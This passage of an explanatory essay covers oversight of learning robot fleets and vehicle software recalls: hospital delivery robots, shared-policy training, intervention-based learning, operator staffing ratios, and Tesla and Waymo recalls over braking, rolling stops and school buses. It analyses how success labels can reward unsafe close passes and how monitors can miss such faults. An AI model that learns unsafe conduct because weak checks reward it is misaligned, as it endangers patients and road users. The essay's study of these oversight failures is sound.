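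"Give way to frail people" is harder to find than "slow" because the robot has to recognise the person, predict where she is going and change its path only when the two of them would meet. The model may well have a direction for walking frames from its earlier training on pictures and text, but that direction may not affect the robot's path. The model may also lack the behaviour that steering is meant to amplify. Häon and colleagues got "low" and "slow" to work on a physical arm after training it on recordings that included low and slow movements. If no porter ever left a metre of space, the hospital's model may not have learned to pass people widely, and somebody would have to record examples.

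A convincing demonstration would change one thing at a time. Engineers could stage the same delivery past a patient with a walking frame, the same patient without it, an empty frame against the wall, and a laundry trolley. If they had found the right part of the network, strengthening it would widen the gap the robot leaves around the patient with the frame without changing its path past the trolley or the empty frame. Weakening it in simulation would narrow the gap. The effect would also have to carry over to corridors outside the training data, persist after quantization, and disappear when the overseer reversed the edit.

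The robot would also need to handle conflicts, for instance by waiting somewhere sensible when a bed is coming the other way. It would have to do all this repeatedly. If it got through 59 staged encounters without a close pass, we could be about 95% confident that it makes one in fewer than one in twenty such encounters.

An edit that passed these tests would be useful even if the network represented nothing like the community's demand that people give way. But Ranjan and Polyzou warn that unlearning could remove a safety constraint as easily as a fault. A supervisor worried about late breakfasts could reduce the robot's tendency to give way by changing one number. Unlike a sentence deleted from a constitution, that change would mean little to anyone reading the file.

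## Supervising fleets that learn together

A fleet is a group of robots that run the same policy independently. If those robots also learn from one another, a behavior that starts on one ward can reach every other ward with the next update. A correction can spread just as fast, but only after somebody notices the problem.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that pool the results of their own work to train one shared policy, a method called Collective Experience Learning.

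### How 96 robots trained one policy

The robots were two-armed AgiBot G2 machines working at tables. For each task, the researchers first trained a vision-language-action model called π0 on human demonstrations. People then watched the robots and took over when a robot went wrong, and the researchers trained the model on those corrections too. From then on, the robots learned only from their own attempts. After each attempt, people labelled it as a success or a failure and reset the table. They also monitored safety.

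A failure label doesn't tell the robot what it should have done instead. The method looks for an answer in other robots' successes:

1. Each robot attempts the task and sends a recording, with its label, to shared storage.
2. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end.
3. It searches the successful attempts of all the robots for the ten stretches that most resemble those three seconds. It then adds a second on either side of each.
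4. Training copies the actions in those stretches more often, and the updated policy goes back to the robots.

The robots never copy actions from failed attempts. Each one-second block of successful actions has a weight *w*, which changes after every search:

new *w* = 0.88 × old *w* + share of the block that lies inside a retrieved stretch

A new block starts with a weight of 0.5. After one search, its weight is 1.44 if the whole block was in a retrieved stretch and 0.44 if none of it was. Training picks blocks in proportion to their weights, so it would copy the first kind of block about 3.3 times as often as the second.

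The five tasks were putting two roses and a leaf in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger and putting the phone in its place, fixing two screws in a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories in a box. The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
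| Flower arrangement | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The final policies also outperformed six remote human operators by an average of 16.7 percentage points. With 16 robots packing phones, the policy succeeded 86.7% of the time with the search for similar successes and 64.2% when training copied all successes equally.

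Larger fleets generally did better, but training with a small fleet could reduce performance. With eight robots, success at phone packaging fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data. The results don't show whether the gains came from variety among the robots or just from more data.

### What a success label leaves out

Some of the scoring rules for the final tests cover conduct. Moving the vase by more than two centimetres counts as a failure, and so does poking the table while assembling the stool. But the rules for phone packaging don't limit how hard the robot may press on the phone, so a robot that scratched the phone could still pass.

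The label applies to a whole attempt, and training can copy actions from any part of a successful one. If the hospital robot passes thirty centimetres from a patient and delivers its tray, the close pass becomes a training example for the whole fleet.

Labelling every contact with a patient as a failure would barely help. Suppose the robots pass close to patients in half of their encounters, and one close pass in fifty ends in contact. Out of 100 encounters, only one would be labelled a failure, leaving 50 wide passes and 49 close ones to train on.

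The search for similar successes could even strengthen the habit. After a contact, the software would look for successful deliveries that resemble the three seconds before it. Many of these would probably be other close passes in the same corridor that ended well, perhaps only by luck, and training would copy them more often. This is less of a problem in phone packaging, where a success that starts out like a failure may show the robot how to recover.

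A second label for acceptable conduct would let the hospital leave close passes out of training, but it would take far more human time. In the 96-robot run, the fleet completed 9,834 attempts in just under seven working hours, or 24 a minute. If checking whether a box is packed takes ten seconds, four people could label every attempt, not counting the time spent on resets. Judging conduct means watching the whole attempt, and an average of 65 robots were working at any moment, so it would take 65 people. A hospital could reduce that number by having software measure each robot's distance from people and send only the doubtful deliveries to a person.

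Deleting the hurried porters' recordings would no longer remove the habit of passing close either. The human demonstrations and corrections never enter the robots' shared storage, which holds only recent successes. In the phone-packaging run, it had room for about 2,400 attempts, or roughly two hours of the fleet's work. By then, the robots are learning the close pass from each other's successes, so the hospital would have to correct the policy and keep new close passes out of the storage.

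### Which robot gets a person's help

Earlier fleets depended on people taking over the controls, so researchers concentrated on which robot a person should help next. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed a measure called return on human effort. For *M* people and *N* robots, it is:

(*M*/*N*) × total reward / (1 + total human time spent helping)

Their best algorithm first helps robots that can't continue, such as a walking robot that has fallen over, then those whose policy is uncertain, and then those likely to get stuck soon. Early in training, however, it leaves stuck robots idle so people can spend their time giving useful demonstrations. In simulations with 100 robots, it achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The researchers also tried the approach with four physical robot arms and two remote operators.

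None of these priorities would direct a person to the hospital robot when it passes too close to a patient. The robot isn't stuck or about to get stuck, and its policy probably isn't uncertain. The algorithm estimates uncertainty by training several networks on different parts of the data and measuring how much they disagree. If every part shows hurried porters, the networks will agree on the close pass.

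The measure also discourages checking. If a person watches a robot for ten minutes and finds nothing wrong, human time goes up and the reward stays the same, so the return falls.

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, a system designed to call a person before something goes wrong. It predicts how the scene in front of a robot will develop and runs two detectors on the prediction. One flags scenes like those that came just before earlier human interventions, and the other flags unfamiliar scenes. When either raises an alert, a person watches and decides whether to take over. Robots and people together completed more than 95% of tasks on average.

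The first detector can only learn about problems that people have already stopped, so if no porter ever interrupted a close pass, it has no examples of one.

The second detector becomes less sensitive as people intervene less. It raises an alert when a scene is further from familiar ones than θ per cent of earlier scenes were, where:

θ = 95.2 − 17.7e^(−3.2*x*)

Here *x* is the share of time the robot works without human intervention. Liu and colleagues' printed formula uses the share of time with intervention, but this is probably a mistake, because it would make the detector more sensitive as robots improve, and they describe the opposite. When *x* is 0, θ is 77.5 and about 22% of scenes like the earlier ones would raise an alert. That falls to about 5% when *x* is 1.

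A system that raises fewer alerts when people intervene less saves time if the robots have improved. But people also intervene less when they are short-staffed, and the system can't distinguish the two causes. It would then raise fewer alerts because nobody had time to respond to earlier ones.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes two later systems, SOP and LWD. SOP continuously collects robots' attempts and human interventions, and sends updated policies back to the fleet. LWD uses reinforcement learning, starting from stored data and continuing with new attempts and interventions.

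Collective Experience Learning stops using interventions after its first stage, partly because human attention is hard to scale. When the researchers trained on interventions alone, success at stool assembly fell from 80% with eight robots to 63.3% with 16. They suggest that people may have been unable to monitor the larger fleet well enough, though the data also changed. Dropping interventions saves a lot of labour, but it also means fewer people watch the robots work.

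### When silence counts as approval

Some methods also learn from when people don't intervene. In Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues' *Learning from Interventions* (2020), an expert watches a car drive itself and takes over only when necessary. The car learns from each takeover that the situation just before it was bad, and how to recover. The method, called Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that whatever the car does on its own is "good enough".

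This uses the expert's time very efficiently. The car learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control. The assumption is reasonable when an attentive expert is watching one car, but in a large fleet, a lack of intervention may only mean that nobody was watching.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the hospital robot's way of passing patients is unacceptable. The table shows how much that estimate should fall when nobody stops the robot, assuming that people never stop an acceptable pass.

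| Who is watching | Chance it is unacceptable after one silent pass | After 100 silent passes |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody who sees every pass and stops 90% of bad ones | 9% | Almost 0% |
| The same person, seeing one pass in 100 | 49.8% | 29% |
| A porter who sees every pass but considers thirty centimetres normal | 50% | 50% |

If the porter doesn't object to one pass, that is good evidence in the first row but very weak evidence in the second. In the third row, watching more passes doesn't help, because the porter wouldn't object anyway.

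The interface could record when someone had a robot's camera view open. Training could then treat silence as weak approval during those periods and ignore it otherwise. An open screen doesn't prove that anyone was paying attention, so a hospital would do better to ask staff to judge a sample of passes. It should also ask patients, who may disagree with the porters about how close a robot should come.

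### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose a hospital group has 500 robots that each ask for help twice an hour, and each request takes three minutes. That is 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, of work every hour. If the operators are busy 70% of the time, the group needs 72 people on duty, or about one for every seven robots. Covering every hour of the week with people who work 40 hours each would take about 300 employees, before holidays and sick leave.

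The spare 30% is necessary because requests come in bursts. If a broken lift stops forty robots at once, staff have 120 minutes of extra work. With 72 people on duty, 22 are free on average and can clear it in about five and a half minutes. With 52, only two are free, and the last robot waits about an hour. One such burst occurred in the 96-robot run, when a single memory problem stopped four robots within two minutes.

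All 72 people are there to answer requests. The group would need extra staff to look for problems that the robots don't report.

Some field evidence suggests that one person can manage many more than seven robots. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied exercises that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran at US Army urban training sites. IEEE Spectrum reported that one person could effectively manage more than 100 ground and aerial vehicles, and that operators were overloaded only 3% of the time in one demanding experiment over several days. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another team in the DARPA programme, describes a field experiment designed for one operator to command more than 150 vehicles.

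Three per cent of an eight-hour shift is about 14 minutes. Adams explains in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commanders' workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they still completed their missions.

Those few minutes could matter a lot for safety, because an operator is probably most overloaded when the robots most need human judgement. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) found that operators' heart rate and skin conductance rose when something unexpected happened, such as a missing resource that forced the operator to send robots to look for an alternative. Both stayed fairly stable during tasks the robots could start straight away.

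An operator who can direct a swarm can't necessarily check how each robot treats people. With 100 robots, the operator can give each one an average of 36 seconds of attention an hour. That may be enough to send a group of robots to a building, but not to notice that one of them passes too close to patients.

### Waymo's remote staff

According to *Advice, not control* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. If the agents were busy 70% of the time, they could give each vehicle about one minute an hour, compared with six minutes for each robot in the hospital example.

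Only some of the vehicles are on the road at any time. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 cars would be moving at once, or 17 for each agent.

These ratios describe how many cars the agents can respond to. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends an agent a request for information, and it can use or reject the advice. The agents don't monitor the cars continuously.

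US Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies for more detail, and their replies describe different ways of managing human attention. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, puts its remote staff on 12-hour shifts and tells them to leave their workstations during breaks. Tesla's team leads audit randomly chosen help requests. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if needed, brings in more staff or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Zoox's practice would suit a hospital well, because it limits the number of working robots to what the staff can handle.

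Waymo also says in its reply that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. It declined to disclose its operator-to-vehicle ratios or how often the cars ask for help, calling both confidential. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to say how often remote staff intervene. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can work out whether 70 agents can comfortably handle the work.

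The senator's report also describes a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The car could have rejected the information but didn't reject it, so the car's final check can fail too.

Auditing help requests might catch a mistake like this one, but it can't catch a car that does something wrong without asking for help. Helping one car also doesn't change how the others behave. Changing the others takes new software, and sometimes a recall.

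### Finding a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 robot-hours would appear about once in fourteen months in a single robot running around the clock, but every 20 hours in a fleet of 500.

A hospital group might review a random 1% of its robots' operation, which would take five people watching around the clock at normal playback speed. They would see the fault about once every 83 days (2,000 hours), and in that time it would occur about 100 times. They would need about 250 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures assume that reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it.

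Searching the recordings for a particular kind of event works much better. Suppose software picks out every moment when a robot comes within a metre of somebody using a walking frame. If these moments make up 0.1% of operation and include 80% of the faults, reviewers would watch only half an hour of recordings each hour and see a fault about every 25 hours. They would find faults 80 times as often with a tenth of the viewing.

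An alert applies the same kind of test while the robot is working, so a person may be able to step in. But even a good alert is usually wrong when the fault is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of faults and gives one false alarm in 100 robot-hours. The fleet would produce five false alarms an hour, and only about one alert in 110 would be real. Checking the false alarms at three minutes each would take just 15 minutes an hour. The harder problem is that staff who have dismissed a hundred false alarms will probably dismiss the next alert too, even if it is real.

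Grouping similar events saves time on ordinary requests. Suppose 300 of the fleet's 1,000 requests an hour are about what to do at a wet-floor sign. If one answer could cover all 300, each hour's requests would take about 35 hours of staff time instead of 50, and the fleet would need about 50 staff instead of 72. But a wrong answer would also reach 300 robots, and one of the signs might be next to a patient who has fallen. Staff should open a few cases from every group, including those that look least like the rest of the group.

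The software behind Collective Experience Learning could also help overseers. It already finds successful attempts that resemble a failure. An overseer who spotted one close pass could use the same search to find others across the fleet, then keep them out of training. Somebody would have to check the results, because the search compares camera images and joint positions and might return harmless passes from the same corridor while missing close ones elsewhere.

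The system also records which version of the policy produced each action. The policy can change many times during a day's training, so a fault that reviewers find in an old recording may already be gone. Knowing the version would let them look for the same fault in recordings from the current policy.

Searches and alerts only find problems that somebody has thought of, so some random review is still worthwhile, and it works well for common faults. Reviewers who check a random 1% of the fleet's operation would see a fault that occurs once in 100 robot-hours after about 20 hours, on average.

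## Correcting and rolling back cars already on the road

Carmakers change how a whole fleet behaves with over-the-air updates, sent wirelessly to thousands of cars. If a manufacturer decides that a defect affects safety, US law requires it to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, even if an update fixes the defect. The manufacturer's report describes the fault, its cause, the dates and the remedy. Robots in hospitals and homes seem to have no comparable public record.

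This kind of correction is legally a recall even if no car goes back to a garage. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes a recall of cars that had trouble detecting chains and gates. Waymo issued the recall months after it had updated all of the cars. A software recall is therefore partly a public record of a correction. The company that made the correction writes the record, so it tends to be detailed but not neutral.

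### Versions, stages and tests

Each release of a car's software has a version number, and the manufacturer records which version each car runs. Without that record, nobody could tell which cars have a fault or whether a complaint concerns the old software or the new.

Before a release, engineers run regression tests, which check that the new version still handles situations the old one handled. They can replay recorded encounters in a simulator or stage scenes on a closed track. Every fault found on the road should become another test, so that a later release can't bring it back unnoticed.

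In a staged rollout, the company updates a few cars first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an update introduces a traffic violation that occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, and each car drives ten hours a day. The table shows what one week at each stage would produce.

| Cars with the update | Hours driven | Expected violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2,100 | 0.2 | 19% |
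| 300 | 21,000 | 2.1 | 88% |
| 3,000 | 210,000 | 21 | Almost 100% |

Thirty cars would probably be too few to reveal the fault. Running 300 for a week would probably reveal it, with about two violations instead of 21, provided someone recognises a violation when it happens.

The company can roll back a bad update as long as the earlier version still works with the cars' current maps and hardware.

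### Tesla withdraws a version over a weekend

In October 2021, Tesla was testing Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta with a limited group of customers. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system and doesn't make a car autonomous. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla wrote, gives this sequence:

1. Late on Saturday 23 October, Tesla released version 2021.36.5.2 to the group.
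2. On Sunday morning, customers began to report false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On affected cars it switched off the warnings and the emergency braking, went back to the nearest available version, or did both.
3. By Sunday evening, engineers could reproduce the fault reliably, had found the cause and had written a corrected version.
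4. They tested the new version overnight and couldn't trigger the fault. On Monday morning they began sending it out and switched the safety features back on.

Tesla decided on a recall the next day. In its first filing with NHTSA, on 29 October, it reported that all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had the corrected version or a later one. It later raised its count of affected cars to 11,728 and reported that all of them had the correction by 12 November.

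The rollback was a temporary fix until Tesla released a new version. For about a day, some cars had emergency braking switched off and would not have braked automatically for a real obstacle. Tesla presumably judged this safer than letting cars brake for no reason in front of other traffic. It knew of no crashes or injuries from the fault.

The cars braked because two onboard chips lost contact, not because of anything the cars had learned. This happened when one chip woke from a low-power state, and it made the neural networks that process video run less consistently. The networks sometimes calculated a negative speed for another vehicle, which triggered the brakes. Retraining the networks would have been the wrong repair, even though the error appeared in their output.

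Tesla could act quickly because the fault was obvious. The car sounded a chime and braked, and the person inside could complain. Tesla received 39 reports that might relate to the problem, about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, a first stage of 1,000 cars would have produced about three reports, with a 96% chance of at least one. It would probably have caught the fault while exposing less than a tenth as many people. When the hospital robot passes close to a patient, no chime sounds, and the patient may not know whom to tell.

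### A rolling stop that worked as designed

Three months later, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because of something it had built on purpose. FSD Beta could take a car through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver has to stop, at up to 5.6 miles an hour without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions. The car had to be approaching such a junction at less than 5.6 miles an hour, and:

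- the function was on in the driver's profile settings
- the car detected no relevant moving cars near the junction
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- it had sufficient visibility
- every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less

Tesla advertised this function. According to CarExpert, it belonged to an "Assertive" mode that also kept a smaller gap to the car in front and changed lanes more often. It had been on the road since October 2020. NHTSA met Tesla to discuss it on 10 and 19 January 2022, and Tesla decided on the recall on 20 January. An update disabling the function was due to start reaching cars in early February, more than 15 months after the function appeared.

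This correction was very simple. Tesla switched off one function and promised to keep it off in later versions, which is much easier than changing a behaviour spread through a network's weights. The report doesn't describe any test that the updated cars made a full stop. A switch should be reliable, but testing the cars at a few staged junctions would have confirmed that it worked.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, disputed the need for a correction. He said there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about two miles an hour and continued only if the view was clear, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or complaints related to the function.

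This is a serious argument, since many human drivers do the same thing and the conditions are fairly cautious. But most of those conditions depend on what the car detects. A full stop gives the car more time to detect a cyclist it has missed and gives the cyclist a clearer signal. The lack of complaints is also weak evidence. Drivers who had chosen the setting presumably liked it, and a pedestrian who stepped back from the kerb would have had no obvious way to report it to Tesla. The hurried porters were poor judges of the close pass for much the same reason.

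Removing one setting did not settle how the cars should behave at intersections. Fortune (2023) reported a recall of all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta because the system could behave incorrectly there and didn't always follow speed limits.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

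Waymo's software put one reasonable norm, "don't block a bus", above another, "stay put for a stopped school bus", so cars moved when they should have stayed put. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, explains that the feature involved had existed before without causing this problem. The remedy was to stop the software from ranking the norms in that order.

The fault is hard to classify as either a learned behaviour or a chosen setting. Engineers designed the feature, but nobody intended it to override a school bus's stop arm. Waymo doesn't specify in its report whether the new prediction method was learned from data, though such methods usually are.

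| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software, which most of the fleet receives by mid-September |
| 22 September | First known event |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the fleet in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
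| 12 January 2026 | An updated car passes a school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known event, and its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. NHTSA acted on a media report from Atlanta, also dated 22 September, which it summarises in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) describes how cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations for the police. A camera on the bus is a useful check because it doesn't depend on Waymo's software detecting its own mistake.

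The first cars received the fix 44 days after the first known event, and the last after 56 days. Waymo reports only "successful validation" before the release, so an outsider can't tell whether its engineers reproduced the fault and showed that it had gone, as Tesla's did. Some of these cars had stopped and then moved off again, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have passed the faulty software. The test has to continue until the bus has retracted its stop arm.

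Rolling out the update in stages also left the old fault in some cars for longer. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the behaviour, the last on 14 November, when the update had not yet reached every car. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused.

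Restricting where or when a fleet operates is often the fastest correction, because nobody has to find the cause first. Waymo did this in April 2026 after an empty car drove into a flooded section of road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the company tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, before recalling 3,791 cars. A hospital could similarly keep its robots out of the narrow corridor while engineers worked on the close pass, as long as someone else delivered the trays.

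On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had fixed the software and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA then asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of where others would go. This is close to an inspection interface, since an investigator could see whether a car had started moving because it expected the bus to move. NHTSA also asked for the software version in each incident, every relevant change since March 2020, and whether Waymo had withdrawn the version before each change.

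### Violations after the update

The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes a memo of 20 November in which the Austin school district counted five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, but that can't explain why the district's total rose from 19 in late November to 24 by mid-January. The rate fell from roughly six violations a month in the autumn to three a month afterwards, though the later period includes the winter holiday. The update probably helped, but it didn't solve the problem.

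In one of the later cases, already mentioned, a remote agent gave a Waymo car wrong information. On 12 January 2026, the car stopped correctly in Austin for a bus that was picking up children. It sent the agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and the agent answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. This account, from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary, and investigators had not yet determined the probable cause.

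The November fix changed what the car does after it recognises a school bus with its signals on. It couldn't help a car that was unsure whether the signals were on and received the wrong answer. Waymo seems to have worked on recognition as well. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the district in December to review data collection on different light patterns.

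In July 2026, Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or because it failed to recognise the zone. An overseer who tests for only one of these faults can easily approve a fix that leaves the other in place.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's fix was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified occurred after Waymo said every car had the fix. As Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, the query is not a finding that the fix failed, and NHTSA treats the total number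 of incidents as confidential.

"Most" is hard to interpret without the total number of incidents. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and almost a year had passed since then. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 35 weeks of school. Most incidents would then have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 0.9. The fleet also drove more in 2026, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. A regulator could show far more clearly whether the update reduced incidents by publishing the number per thousand encounters with school buses, before and after the update.

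The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This could be true even if most incidents came after the fix, because they could have happened between November and March. If accurate, the claim is good evidence of improvement, because the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the original fault came in about seven weeks, and at that rate another 20 weeks of school would have brought about 34. But it doesn't show which change helped, and the cars could still commit violations that cameras miss or police don't pursue.

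### What 30,000 clean hours can show

A fleet can collect evidence about a fix quickly, but the amount needed is easy to underestimate. Suppose violations occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour of driving. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−30,000*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = 3.0/30,000 = 1/10,000

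If the cars drive 30,000 vehicle-hours without a violation, the violation rate is below about 1 in 10,000 hours, at 95% confidence. One violation in those hours would raise that upper limit to about 1 in 6,300.

A fleet of 3,000 cars would drive 30,000 hours in ten hours. At a rate of one violation per 10,000 hours, that fleet could still average three violations every ten hours, so passing this test doesn't mean violations would be rare across the city.

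The calculation also assumes that conditions in those hours are representative. Ten hours overnight or a week in July would include almost no encounters with school buses, so a software change released in the summer could show no violations until term began. Counting encounters with stopped school buses makes more sense than counting hours. After 3,000 encounters without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate would be about 1 in 1,000 encounters. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that its cars have thousands of school bus encounters a week, so the company could gather that much evidence in about a week of term time or less.

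A company has to restart its count of hours driven after every significant change to the software, because hours driven with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. If it releases updates every few weeks, it may never collect enough hours on any one version to rule out a rare fault. It then has to rely more on regression tests, which can stage in an afternoon a situation that occurs once a month on the road.

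The hospital's fleet is much smaller. Its forty robots make 2,000 deliveries a day, and about ten of these involve a patient using a walking frame in a narrow stretch. The hospital would need 30 days, or about 300 such encounters, without a close pass to support the claim that close passes happen in fewer than 1 in 100. Staff could stage 300 encounters sooner, but colleagues with borrowed frames would probably move more predictably than patients.

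### Road manners as company policy

In its recall report, Waymo attributed the fault behind its cars' school bus violations to new predictions, and didn't mention a decision to make the cars drive more assertively. Some reporting has presented the violations as a side effect of an effort to do that, and has suggested that the cars are picking up dangerous human habits. A feature that keeps a car from holding up a bus does make the car more likely to move, but the recall report doesn't otherwise support this account.

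Waymo's chief safety officer referred to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers around Austin's school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. Software that learned from this traffic would learn that many drivers don't stop, although the law and the school district demand it. Malle and colleagues' requirement that a robot represent compliance with a norm separately from demand for it is useful here, because a norm still applies when many people break it.

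Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it also claimed its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That may well be right, but an average over all driving can hide a fault that appears only beside school buses, just as the hospital robot's 99% success rate hides its close passes.

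Assertive driving is harder to oversee than traffic violations because much of it is legal. Police don't ticket a car for accepting a gap of one and a half metres instead of two. A company can shorten its passengers' trips by having cars accept smaller gaps or set off sooner after a pedestrian has passed, but pedestrians then lose some comfort and perhaps some safety without having any say. Outsiders could at least object to Tesla's Assertive mode because it had a name and a description.

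A company could make such changes visible by measuring how its cars treat other road users before and after each release. It could publish the typical gap its cars leave beside pedestrians and cyclists, how long they wait at crossings, and how often they make another driver brake. The maker of a hospital robot could similarly chart how far the robot stays from patients under each version. If deliveries became 5% faster after an update, the chart would show whether the robot was also passing closer to patients.

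### What a rollback leaves behind

Waymo could in principle have gone back to the software it used before the 20 August release, since the fault appeared only with that release. It sent out a new version instead and didn't explain the choice in its report. Going back might have been quicker, but it would also have restored any faults the August release had fixed.

Some of them may have been school bus faults. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. Any violations before the August release must have had another cause, and the older software might have repeated them.

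A rollback can restore an old fault without anyone objecting, because the "last known good version" was judged good only by the standards and tests of its time. In Tesla's weekend rollback of October 2021, cars went back to an earlier version of FSD Beta that could roll through stop signs, as could every FSD Beta release since October 2020. Nobody counted this as a defect until January 2022.

Rolling back also discards later corrections that worked. Waymo's November release contained other improvements to how its cars behave around school buses. If the urgent fix had caused a new problem, such as cars that stayed stopped after a bus had left, returning to the October software would have removed those improvements and restored the original fault. Smaller releases and separate switches for separate functions reduce this loss. A removable adapter is the closest equivalent to a switch for behaviour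 stored in a neural network's weights.

A rollback also leaves in place the data from which a robot learned its fault. Suppose an update on Monday makes a hospital's forty robots pass close to patients, and the hospital restores the previous version on Friday evening. In those five days the robots have recorded 10,000 deliveries, about 50 of which include a close pass in a narrow stretch. Engineers need to label each recording with the software version that produced it, then exclude or relabel the bad passes before training the next version.

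Some causes lie outside the software. Restoring an earlier version would not have corrected the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin. Correcting it would have required better training for the agents, a clearer camera view, or a second opinion before a car passes something that looks like a school bus.

A rollback needs testing like any other release, because maps, sensors and the servers that the cars communicate with may all have changed since the old version last ran. NHTSA asked Waymo whether its modified components were interchangeable with earlier ones. A hospital could check whether an old version still works by restoring it on one robot every few months and running the full set of regression tests, including any written since that version was in use. The hospital would then know in advance which faults a rollback would bring back.

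## Who may change the rules, and what must be recorded

The American recall reports describe corrections to faults in vehicles already on the road. European law also sets requirements that makers must meet before they sell a robot, and some deal directly with machines that learn. Most are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It covers most powered machines with moving parts, which almost certainly includes the hospital's delivery robot. It excludes cars, which have their own rules.

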